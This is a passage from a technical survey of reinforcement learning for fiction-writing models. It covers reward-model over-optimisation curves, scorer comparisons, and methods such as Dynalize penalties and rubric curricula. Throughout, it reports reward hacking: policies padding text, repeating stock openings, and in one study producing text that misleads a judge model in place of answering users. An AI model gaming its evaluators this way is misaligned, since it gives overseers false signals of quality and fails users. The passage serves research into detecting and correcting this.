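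The comparing model trained the better policy but was less accurate than the scalar model. On two sets of human preferences about Chinese writing, it was right 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the scalar model. Jia and colleagues stopped training the comparing model early because their procedure was by then rejecting more than 95% of the training examples as uninformative. The comparing model also reasons before it judges, and it was trained on about 10,000 writing pairs, while the scalar model was trained on 200,000 pairs of all kinds. The optimisers differ too, so the experiment can't show which change prevented the gibberish.

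The choice of reward mattered less when training started from a model that could already write well. Jia and colleagues also trained Alibaba's fine-tuned model both ways and had people compare the results on 166 prompts. People preferred the version trained with comparisons on 28 prompts and the other version on 18, and called the remaining 120 equal. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide nearly one time in five. The evidence of a gain over the starting model is much stronger, at 47 prompts to 13.

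### Several rewards at once

One score has to cover everything from a story's length to its plot. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used three rewards to train an open 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of thousands of words.

The first reward is for length. Another language model estimates a suitable range from the request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text within the range gets a reward of 1. A shorter text gets its length divided by the lower limit, and a longer one loses reward in proportion to the excess. The second reward is for quality and comes from a scalar reward model trained on people's preferences. The third is for format. It checks that the policy writes one passage of planning followed by one finished text, and it penalises repetition.

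If the software added the rewards, the one with the largest numbers would dominate. Wu and colleagues therefore turn each reward into an advantage within the group of drafts and average the three advantages. GRPO's division by the standard deviation puts the advantages on the same scale, but it exaggerates small differences when a reward barely varies. Suppose that the four drafts from the earlier GRPO example, with quality scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, answer a request for a 3,000-word story. Draft 4 has 2,673 words, 27 short of the accepted range, so its length reward is 0.99. The other drafts are within the range, and all four have the right format.

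| Draft | Quality advantage | Length advantage | Format advantage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.58 | 0 | +0.13 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.58 | 0 | +0.26 |
| 4 | +1.4 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.11 |

Training would make draft 4, the best-written draft, less likely because it is 27 words short. Without the division, the shortfall would hardly count against it, but the developer would have to choose the weights of the three rewards by hand.

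Wu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero and trained for 150 steps. They compared three versions of the model with six others on 100 writing requests and summarised the results as *Elo ratings*, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 400-point lead means ten wins for each loss. The version that wrote without planning scored 668, the one that planned first scored 1,221, and a third that planned and had further pretraining, mostly on books, scored 1,447.

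Those ratings may overstate the policy's quality. Qwen2.5-72B judged the comparisons, and Wu and colleagues had built their quality reward on the same model, so the judge and the reward could share biases. Human annotators also preferred the final model to DeepSeek-R1 and to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, though they declared more ties than an automatic judge did. On WritingBench the final model scored 8.69 overall but 8.4 for literature and art, its lowest score in the six subject areas and below DeepSeek-R1's 8.6. A model prone to gibberish scored 8.87 on the same test, so these differences mean little.

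Extra rewards didn't stop reward hacking. Wu and colleagues report that the policy used stock openings such as "Early morning" and impressive but unnecessary words, because the quality scorer favoured both. To reach the required length, it sometimes repeated passages with small changes, and the repetition check didn't catch them. Each added reward rules out some bad drafts but also gives the policy something new to exploit.

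### Where quality turns down

The stopping point is hard to choose because the reward usually keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed thousands of measurements, and human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the large model's scores as the reference for quality.

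For reinforcement learning, the quality of the policy's answers followed the curve

R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R is the improvement over that model, measured in standard deviations of the large model's scores. The constant a describes how quickly quality rises, and b describes how quickly the scorer's errors eat into the gain.

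Quality peaks where the slope of the curve, a − b ln d − b, is zero, which is at ln d = a/b − 1. It falls back to its starting level when a = b ln d, or ln d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.4 (values chosen for illustration), the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence (d²) of about 20. Quality is back at its starting level at d = e^2.5, or about 12.2, which is a KL divergence of about 148.

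| KL divergence | d | Improvement in quality | Share of the best improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 | 95% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 | 93% |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 | 62% |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 | 0% |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, so a developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses only about 5% of the gain, and stopping at double loses about 8%, whatever the values of a and b. Gao and colleagues also found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. On this curve, a run that peaks at step 100 would lose its entire gain by about step 270. Checking the writing every 20 steps would be often enough to stop close to the peak, provided the check is sound.

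A larger scorer delays the fall. In these experiments, a stayed about the same for scorers of every size, while b shrank steadily as the scorers grew. If b in the example drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 106, and the best improvement rises from 1.8 to 3.1. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

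More surprisingly, quality at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty only made the run settle earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their other settings. If it holds more widely, choosing the strength of the penalty and choosing the number of steps are largely the same decision. The number of steps is easier to correct, because a developer can save copies of the policy during the run and go back to an earlier one, whereas correcting a badly chosen penalty requires training again.

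A developer can't copy a and b from this work into a run on fiction, because the policies were answering general instructions and the models are old and small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge a deeper limit. They defined the large model's scores as correct, so the curve shows only the damage done when a small model reproduces those scores imperfectly. If raters prefer ornate endings to good ones, their approval could keep rising while the stories get worse.

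### Direct training and the supply of comparisons

DPO has no separate reward model, but training with it can also go too far. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 as the reference evaluator. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted the results well, and a parabola in d fitted them about equally well. With a weak penalty, the models wrote their best summaries after seeing only a quarter of the training pairs. Among models of the same size, those that predicted the preferences more accurately didn't write noticeably better summaries.

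More recent work connects the useful amount of drift to the number of comparisons behind the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√( min( K, ln M ) )

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. The reasoning resembles picking the tallest person from a crowd. The tallest of 1,000 people isn't much taller than the tallest of 100, and comparisons can only identify good answers among those they cover. Once K passes ln M, more drift brings no further improvement and risks exploiting the scorer.

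If every comparison is equally informative about every prompt, increasing comparisons from 5,000 to 50,000 raises ln M from 8.5 to 10.8, which increases the useful drift by 27% and the achievable improvement by 13%. A developer who already has several thousand votes may therefore do better to spend the rest of the budget on raters who read more closely. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons of general chat answers very well. However, Aouad and colleagues moved the policy by picking the best of many drafts or by reweighting them, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. So ln M shows how the limit grows with more data, but it doesn't give the limit to set for a GRPO run.

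### Accurate scorers and worse stories

None of these curves came from experiments on fiction. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar experiment on pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs as the reference evaluator, and it agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of pairs held back from training. They then used its labels on about 22,000 further pairs of human-written stories to train smaller scorers with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

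The researchers trained two kinds of generative scorer at each size. The letter-only scorers learned by imitating the correct letters, and the reasoning scorers learned through GRPO, with a reward for ending in the correct letter. The reasoning scorers were more accurate at every size.

Training a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised its accuracy only from 60.0% to 64.7%, while GRPO raised it to 83.2%. This is further evidence that training by imitation, rather than reasoning itself, limited the accuracy of LitBench's own reasoning model.

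The researchers then used online DPO to train one policy with each scorer. For every prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the scorer compared them in both orders. Pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out were discarded. With 192 prompts per step and about 460 steps, each run produced roughly 177,000 stories. Every ten steps, the reference evaluator compared the current policy's stories with those of other policies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings.

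The letter-only scorers, despite their lower accuracy, trained the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight settings:

| Policy's parameters | Scorer's parameters | Lead of the letter-only run at its peak (95% interval) | Share of wins that the lead implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
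| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

The interval for the letter-only scorers' lead is entirely above zero in five of the eight settings. The intervals come from resampling the comparisons between finished stories, so they don't include the variation from training each policy again. Each run's peak is also the highest of about 47 ratings, which favours runs whose ratings fluctuate more. Averaging each run's five best ratings reduces that problem, and the letter-only scorers still led in seven of the eight settings.

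One run, which trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a reasoning scorer of the same size, shows over-optimisation clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that scorer rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference evaluator fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but the 302-point fall means that the reference evaluator would rate the earlier stories higher in about 85% of comparisons. Across all eight settings, policies trained with reasoning scorers lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for those trained with letter-only scorers. With a reasoning scorer, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, less than a third of the way through the run.

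Raychev and colleagues don't know why the reasoning scorers did worse. GRPO rewarded their reasoning only for reaching the right verdict on human stories, so the reasoning may have stopped being reliable on the policy's stories. Consistent with this, a reasoning scorer saved after 250 steps of its own training produced a better policy than the same scorer saved 50 steps later, even though the earlier version was less accurate (79.2% against 82.3%). The extra accuracy may have come from learning peculiarities of the human stories. But the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the two kinds of scorer also differ in how they were trained. In *Writing-Zero*, a scorer that reasons produced a better policy than a more accurate scalar model did.

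A policy can learn from a scorer only if the scorer is more accurate than chance, and Li and colleagues got much better stories by replacing a scalar scorer that was close to chance. Above that level, accuracy seems a poor way to choose between scorers of different kinds. A short training run with each candidate takes more compute than an accuracy test, but it measures something much closer to what the developer needs to know.

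### Larger scorers and weaker penalties

Among letter-only scorers, larger ones gave better results. For policies with 4 billion parameters, the five best ratings averaged 1,467 with a scorer of 4 billion parameters, 1,513 with one of 8 billion and 1,630 with one of 14 billion. The gains therefore continued even when the scorer was larger than the policy. The pattern was less regular for reasoning scorers, where 8 billion parameters gave 1,488 and 14 billion gave 1,437.

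Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 runs. For letter-only scorers, each doubling of the scorer's size was associated with 136 more points, and each doubling of the policy's size with 176 more. A formula with six adjustable numbers will fit 16 runs fairly well in any case, so these figures summarise the experiment and shouldn't be used to predict other runs.

A policy with 8 billion parameters, trained with a scorer of 4 billion, reached a rating of 1,645. A policy with 4 billion, trained with a scorer of 14 billion, reached almost the same rating, 1,630. The scorer is needed only during training, but the policy has to run every time somebody asks for a story. For a product with many users, the smaller policy could therefore be much cheaper over the product's lifetime.

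Weaker penalties on drift also gave higher ratings. In a separate set of runs with a letter-only scorer, the researchers tried five values of β from 0.1 down to 0.002. The peak rating rose from below 400 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The reference evaluator's ratings rose along with the scorer's, so the policies with weak penalties weren't simply exploiting the scorer.

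A developer who drops the penalty still has to control drift. The runs lasted only about 260 steps, and a policy under a strong penalty changes slowly. If the penalty mostly acts like stopping early, as Gao and colleagues found, the policies at β = 0.1 may have been far short of their peak when training ended, and those at β = 0.002 might have passed theirs in a longer run. The records of KL divergence don't settle this, because the researchers smoothed them before saving and can't fully reconstruct how. When β is as low as 0.002, the penalty hardly limits how far the policy drifts, so the developer has to limit drift by choosing when to stop.

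### How far the ratings can be trusted

All these ratings come from one reference evaluator, which was trained on Reddit votes on human stories. Its 79% agreement with those votes doesn't measure how well it judges stories from a model trained for hundreds of steps. It also outputs only a letter, belongs to the same Qwen family as the scorers and supplied the labels used to train them. If letter-only models share some bias about unfamiliar stories, the letter-only scorers would have had an advantage unrelated to the quality of the writing.

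Raychev and colleagues tried a second judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, on the best stories from two of the settings with a 4-billion-parameter policy. It preferred the stories from the letter-only runs in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. The researchers call this inconclusive. It is inconclusive about which stories are better, but it does count against the size of the leads in the table:

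| Scorer's parameters | Wins implied by the reference evaluator's ratings | Wins according to the second judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 69% | 17 of 40, or 43% (29% to 58%) |
| 14 billion | 82% | 25 of 40, or 63% (47% to 76%) |

In both settings, the share implied by the reference evaluator lies outside the second judge's interval. The second judge had different instructions and read each pair in only one order, so it isn't clearly more reliable. But the lead mostly disappears when another model from the same family does the judging, so it is weak evidence for preferring one kind of scorer. No human readers compared the stories.

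Another reason for caution is that the reference evaluator compared stories two at a time, so it could not detect when most of a run's stories opened alike. In the setting where the policy and the scorer each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the letter-only run's peak began with the same line, and they repeated more lines than the stories from the matching reasoning run. The evaluator still gave the letter-only run a lead of 135 points. A developer who used its ratings to decide when to stop would have saved the policy from that peak as the best version.

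## Finding and correcting what the model exploits

Habits such as the shared opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories usually start by accident. A draft happens to contain a feature to which the scorer gives a slightly higher score. The draft therefore scores above the average for its prompt, and the optimiser makes the feature a little more common in the next batch. More drafts then receive the extra reward, and the feature spreads.

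### How a small preference takes over

Suppose that 1% of a policy's stories end with a wedding and that each update multiplies the odds of such an ending by 1.05 (both numbers are invented). The share of stories that end with a wedding rises to about 10% after 50 updates, 57% after 100, and 94% after 150. A developer who read 30 stories at update 50 would find about three weddings and probably see no problem. The repetition doesn't show up in the scores either, since a wedding may be a good ending for any one story.

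GRPO also makes a late correction harder than an early one, because a penalty on weddings has an effect only in groups where some drafts have a wedding and others don't. Almost every group of 16 is mixed when 57% of drafts have a wedding. When 99% do, every draft has one in about 85% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from the penalty in those groups.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a writer known as Janus, describes an early OpenAI model whose reward favoured positive sentiment and whose stories ended in wedding parties. Almost any plot can reach a wedding within a few sentences, so a wedding is an easy way to make a story sound happy. The *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, a collection of links on the essayist Gwern's website, lists that part of the post as "Inescapable Wedding Parties". The directory also lists *Generating the Funniest Joke With RL* (2025), in which a writer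 called agg trained a model on GPT-4.1's ratings of jokes. The model learned to append "bonus" jokes, presumably because adding a second joke is easier than improving the first.

### Text that misleads the judges

To find out whether a rising reward reflects better quality, developers usually compare it with a reference evaluator's score and check whether that score rises and then falls, as Gao and colleagues described. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which this check fails, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They used its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, which score answers from 0 to 9, and then trained policies against those judges on general instructions.

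Most policies trained with judges that gave a mark straight away eventually earned close to the full 9 points from them, but gpt-oss-120b's marks for the same answers rose and then fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but gpt-oss-120b's marks eventually fell for every policy. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented the fall.

Other judges reasoned before giving a mark. When policies were trained with these judges, their marks from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers read the answers and found that a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B was no longer doing what users asked. It was producing text that misled the judge into giving high marks, using the same approach in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to guard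 against this approach, but it still failed to detect it.

The text also worked on a public test that the policy had not trained for. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed model, the policy scored 89.6%, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compares answers scored 90.8% by similar means, so judging in pairs did not prevent the problem. However, policies trained from two Qwen models scored much lower. A judge from another company might have been harder to mislead, because GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b.

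The reasoning judges had learned partly by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that stage, the policies returned to the usual pattern, in which the reward rose while gpt-oss-120b's marks fell. One explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the reference evaluator closely also picks up its weaknesses, so text that misleads one will mislead the other. A reference evaluator is a better check if it had no part in training the scorer.

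The sudden jump in this policy's marks was a good reason to read its answers, and reading a few was enough to expose the exploit. Exploits in fiction are often subtler. A story can be competent on its own and still contain an image that appears in half the model's other stories, and a developer will notice the repetition only by reading many of them together.

### Tracing one odd word to its source

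OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how a company traced such a habit, though in the style of ChatGPT's replies rather than in fiction. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look serious at the time.

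Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in replies written with "Nerdy", a playful personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often per reply in Nerdy replies as in the others.

The team then looked for a reward that could explain this. It compared the scores of outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, so a difference could not come from some tasks being better suited to goblins. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The people who designed that reward had wanted playful language, and outputs evidently got credit for it when they used a goblin in a metaphor.

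Goblins also appeared in other styles, where the Nerdy reward had never applied. During training, goblin mentions without the Nerdy instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred. It may have spread through the model's parameters, which all the styles share, or through the reuse of outputs. OpenAI uses some of a model's own replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a word that became common through reward could enter the examples and become more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI doesn't say how much each route contributed.

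OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, so it also had the habit of mentioning creatures, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning goblins.

The same filter would damage a model meant for fiction, because goblins belong in fairy tales. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A more serious concern for fiction is that habits rewarded in one style can spread to others. If a company rewards gothic imagery in horror stories, the model may also use it in comedies, especially if the company reuses the model's stories as training examples.

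### Penalties written during training

OpenAI took months to find its models' habit of mentioning goblins. Baldo and colleagues try to find and correct such habits within a single training run, using a method they call Dynalize. The reward model still supplies the main score, and two other language models look for exploits and penalise them.

Every five training steps, a language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent drafts, two from each of 16 prompts. It also receives their scores, whether each beat its group's average, and the penalties already in force. It looks in the drafts for bad habits that the reward model favours, and describes each habit so that a judge can recognise it in a single story. Each round adds at most one penalty, which needs evidence from at least two prompts and must not overlap with an existing penalty. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new draft against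 the whole list. The software drops a penalty once no draft in a step triggers it.

The reward for a draft becomes

r(x, y) = s(x, y) − λ ( h₁(x, y) + h₂(x, y) + … + hₙ(x, y) )

where s is the reward model's score and n is the number of penalties in force. Each h is 1 if the judge finds that habit in the draft and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is 0.5. A story that scores 12.0 but has three of the habits ends up with 10.5, so it now loses to a story that scores 11.0 and has none. The penalty may be too small for a strong bias, though. If the reward model overrates a habit by 0.8 points, the habit still gains 0.3 after the penalty and can keep spreading, only more slowly.

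For fiction, the researchers trained an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters against LitBench's reward model and measured its progress on an outside benchmark, where a language model marks 96 of its stories:

| Training | Benchmark, best | Benchmark, steps 150–200 | Benchmark, step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
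| Reward model and penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the policy lost 4.1 points after its peak as its reward rose, compared with 1.6 points when penalties were added. The penalties slowed the decline without stopping it and allowed a higher peak. The last column shows how misleading the reward had become. For two stories with scores 1.26 apart, the reward model predicts that raters would prefer the higher-scoring one 78% of the time, yet the stories with the higher average reward did worse on the benchmark.

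By the end of the run without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The reward model doesn't score the policy's reasoning, but the share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, also rose from 1% to 59%.

GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties for fiction over the 200 steps. One covers inflated stakes, such as a single sheep preventing the destruction of a continent. Another covers opponents who abandon their whole outlook after one short speech, and a third covers twists which reveal that the hero's worst deed secretly saved lives. Most readers would call these faults. But the list also penalises repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain and inserting documents such as log entries into the story. Both are ordinary literary devices, and *Dracula* consists almost entirely of documents.

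Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that a habit can be harmless in one text and become a problem only when it appears in most texts, but their formula penalizes the first story with a refrain as much as the thousandth. A penalty that applied only when a device appeared in more than, say, 5% of stories would fit the problem better. Some penalties also overlap despite the check for duplicates. Three of them cover excessive length, repeated confrontations and drawn-out epilogues, so if all three applied, one long story could lose 1.5 points for much the same fault.

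The sample of 32 drafts limits how early the method can act. A habit found in 1% of drafts has only about a one in 25 chance of appearing under at least two of the 16 prompts, while a habit found in 10% has about a five in six chance. With a round every five steps, GLM 5.2 would probably have enough evidence soon after a habit reached 10% of drafts, when most groups still contain drafts without it, but it would then have to identify the habit as a fault.

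A second experiment, on a counselling chatbot's replies, gives clearer evidence that the penalties themselves cause the difference. Without them, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way until a penalty covering such openings took effect.

The benchmark results for fiction call for more caution because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark. A policy that avoided what GLM 5.2 marks down would score well whether or not readers liked the stories. For counselling, the researchers had two other models judge the same conversations, and both also rated the version with penalties higher. They report no such check for fiction and no comparison by human readers.

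### Repairing the reward model

A list of exploits can also be used to try to improve the reward model. Baldo and colleagues did this for counselling. They made about 15,000 new preference pairs, each ranking a highly scored reply that triggered no penalties above a reply that triggered at least one. They added these to the original set of about 30,000 examples and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, rising from 78.5% to 78.6%.

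Retraining the reward model didn't stop the hacking, and it seems to have created new weaknesses without fully removing the old ones. When the researchers trained a policy against the new reward model without penalties, quality on the outside benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. They also ran Dynalize with the new reward model and describe the habits it found as mostly different from the first set. One new habit was ending a conversation with a fragment such as "Night." The earlier exploits had mostly made replies longer, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to overrate short ones. Some old habits also remained, including asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words before asking anything.

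Giving the reward model more of the policy's output didn't help either. In another counselling run, it scored up to four of the policy's replies within one conversation, where a repeated opening is obvious, but the same rise and fall appeared. Nobody has reported a similar test for fiction, in which the reward model is given several of a policy's stories together.

Developers can also train an *ensemble* of several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose three reward models misjudge stories that explain their moral by +0.8, +0.1 and −0.3 points. The average error is only 0.2, and using the lowest score would remove these stories' unearned advantage altogether. If all three models learned from raters who liked such endings, their errors might be +0.8, +0.7 and +0.6. The average would then be 0.7 and the lowest 0.6, so the policy could still exploit the shared error. In *Helping or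 Herding?* (2024), Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. This is one of two ensemble studies that Baldo and colleagues cite, and neither is about fiction. An ensemble also takes more computation to run, because every member has to score every draft.

### Changing the criteria as the model learns

If the rubric is fixed, an exploit can spread throughout the training run. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) instead adds criteria during training. It starts with one, whether the story does what the prompt asks, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13, with originality last. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest counts for 50% and each of the others for 12.5%.

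The choice of 100 steps came from runs that each trained a policy on a single criterion. A policy trained only for plot coherence, for example, kept getting better at it. But on average across these runs, the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, which is Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters in the main experiments. It compares every pair of the eight drafts for a prompt, one criterion at a time, and each draft's reward is its share of wins. With all 13 criteria, each prompt needs at least 364 comparisons.

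Using a model to judge itself may sound circular, but recognising a better story can be easier than writing one. Motwani and colleagues give a formula for when the method can work. Let the judge choose between two drafts. The expected improvement in quality over a random choice is

gain = μ × ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two drafts, and ν is the judge's skill. The skill is how far the judge's rate of choosing the better draft exceeds one half, with pairs counting for more when their quality differs more. If two drafts differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

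Progress stops if all the drafts become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the policy has found an exploit that the judge scores highly, ν can become negative, and training then makes the stories worse. More drafts or steps won't help then, and the developer has to change the judge or its criteria.

*RARE* (2026) applies a related idea to video scripts, revising the rubric in response to what happens during training, partly because more of the original criteria stop distinguishing between drafts as training goes on. At three points, the researchers continued training from the same state twice, once with the old rubric and once with a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts on a fixed set of measures.

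In medical tasks, *MetaRubric* (2026) found that training on the final rubric from the start, without the revisions, recovered only 5.0% of the full method's gain in one case and 20.7% in another. The order in which a policy meets the criteria seems to matter, at least in those tasks. A developer who copied the final list of penalties from someone else's Dynalize run might likewise gain less than expected.

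### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a way of varying the rubric during training that uses far fewer resources. At each training step, the software leaves a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward. It scores all the drafts for a prompt on the same criteria, so that no draft gets a higher score just because its criteria were easier. An exploit that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps when that criterion is missing.

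The experiments covered medical and science questions, not fiction. A stronger judge, too expensive to use for every draft, scored the policies every 20 steps. On the science questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on the full rubric peaked near step 200 and lost 21.5 points by step 600. With about 50% of the criteria dropped, it lost 16.4 points. The best scores were almost the same, at 67.5 and 69.8. Dropping criteria therefore mainly limits the damage from training too long, and a developer who stops near the peak would gain little from it.

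Dropout works less well if several criteria reward the same thing. The fiction rubric of Motwani and colleagues mentions imagery or sensory detail under three headings: showing instead of telling, atmosphere, and originality. If the software drops each criterion independently half the time, it drops all three together on only one step in eight, and on the other seven a policy can still earn reward for overusing imagery. To handle such overlap, Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which gave better results than independent dropout in both subjects and at every model size.

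They also tested the method of Tyagi and colleagues, which shifts weight towards the criteria on which the current drafts differ. Late in training on the medical questions, it scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged rubric and 30.1 for 50% dropout. Drafts may differ most on the criteria that the policy is just learning to exploit, in which case extra weight would speed up the exploitation.

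### The corrections compared on fiction

Motwani and colleagues tested versions of several of these corrections on the same story-writing task, which allows a more direct comparison. The figures show how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained policy's stories to those of the starting model on two benchmarks:

| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the full rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% |
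| Marks, with criteria dropped at random | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Marks, with criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Comparisons on the full rubric | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Comparisons, with criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Replacing marks with comparisons helped on both benchmarks, whether or not the criteria changed during training. Dropout raised the result on one benchmark and lowered it on the other. Gradually adding the criteria made little difference to a policy trained on marks, and added 4.3 points and 1.1 points for policies trained on comparisons. A FictionBench test uses only 40 pairs of stories, so a difference of 4.3 points could easily be chance.

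The researchers also repeated the full method with the criteria in three random orders. On FictionBench, these runs scored 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, all above the 69.6% for comparisons on the full rubric, which is some support for adding criteria gradually. On Creative Writing v3, they scored 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, and only the third exceeded the 68.2% for comparisons on the full rubric.

Creative Writing v3 also gives Elo ratings, which are 1,577 for gradual criteria, 1,195 for comparisons on the full rubric and 1,000 for the starting model. On the usual Elo scale, a 577-point lead means winning about 96% of the time, but the policy trained with gradual criteria won only 69.3% of its comparisons with the starting model. The ratings therefore can't have their usual meaning, and the win rates are easier to interpret. When Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge instead, it preferred the trained policy's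 stories 59.2% of the time but gave them a slightly lower average mark than the starting model's, 40.0 against 40.8.

Human readers judged only the full method. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from the trained policy and the other from the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time and agreed unanimously on 70.8% of the comparisons. This is better evidence than any of the automatic scores, and it shows that professional readers prefer a small model's stories after training with the full method. It doesn't show whether the growing rubric contributed. To test that, the annotators would have to compare these stories with those of the policy that trained on comparisons with all 13 criteria from the start.

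## Keeping the stories different from one another

Nearly every scorer described so far evaluates one or two drafts for a single prompt, so its reward doesn't depend on the policy's other stories. As a result, the same opening line, the word "galactic" or a goblin can recur throughout a model's output while each text still scores well.

### Why scoring stories alone narrows the set

If training maximised only the reward, the best possible policy would write its highest-scoring story every time. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when several responses have the same reward, a policy that always writes one of them does as well as a policy that writes them all.

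Developers rely on the penalty on drift to preserve variety, and the formula for the ideal policy shows how far it can. The formula follows from a short argument. For one prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sums run over all possible stories y. Moving a tiny amount of probability to a story changes this total at a rate of r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − β. At the optimum, that rate has to be the same for every story, because otherwise moving probability from a story with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would still improve the total. So r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) equals some constant c for every story, and rearranging gives

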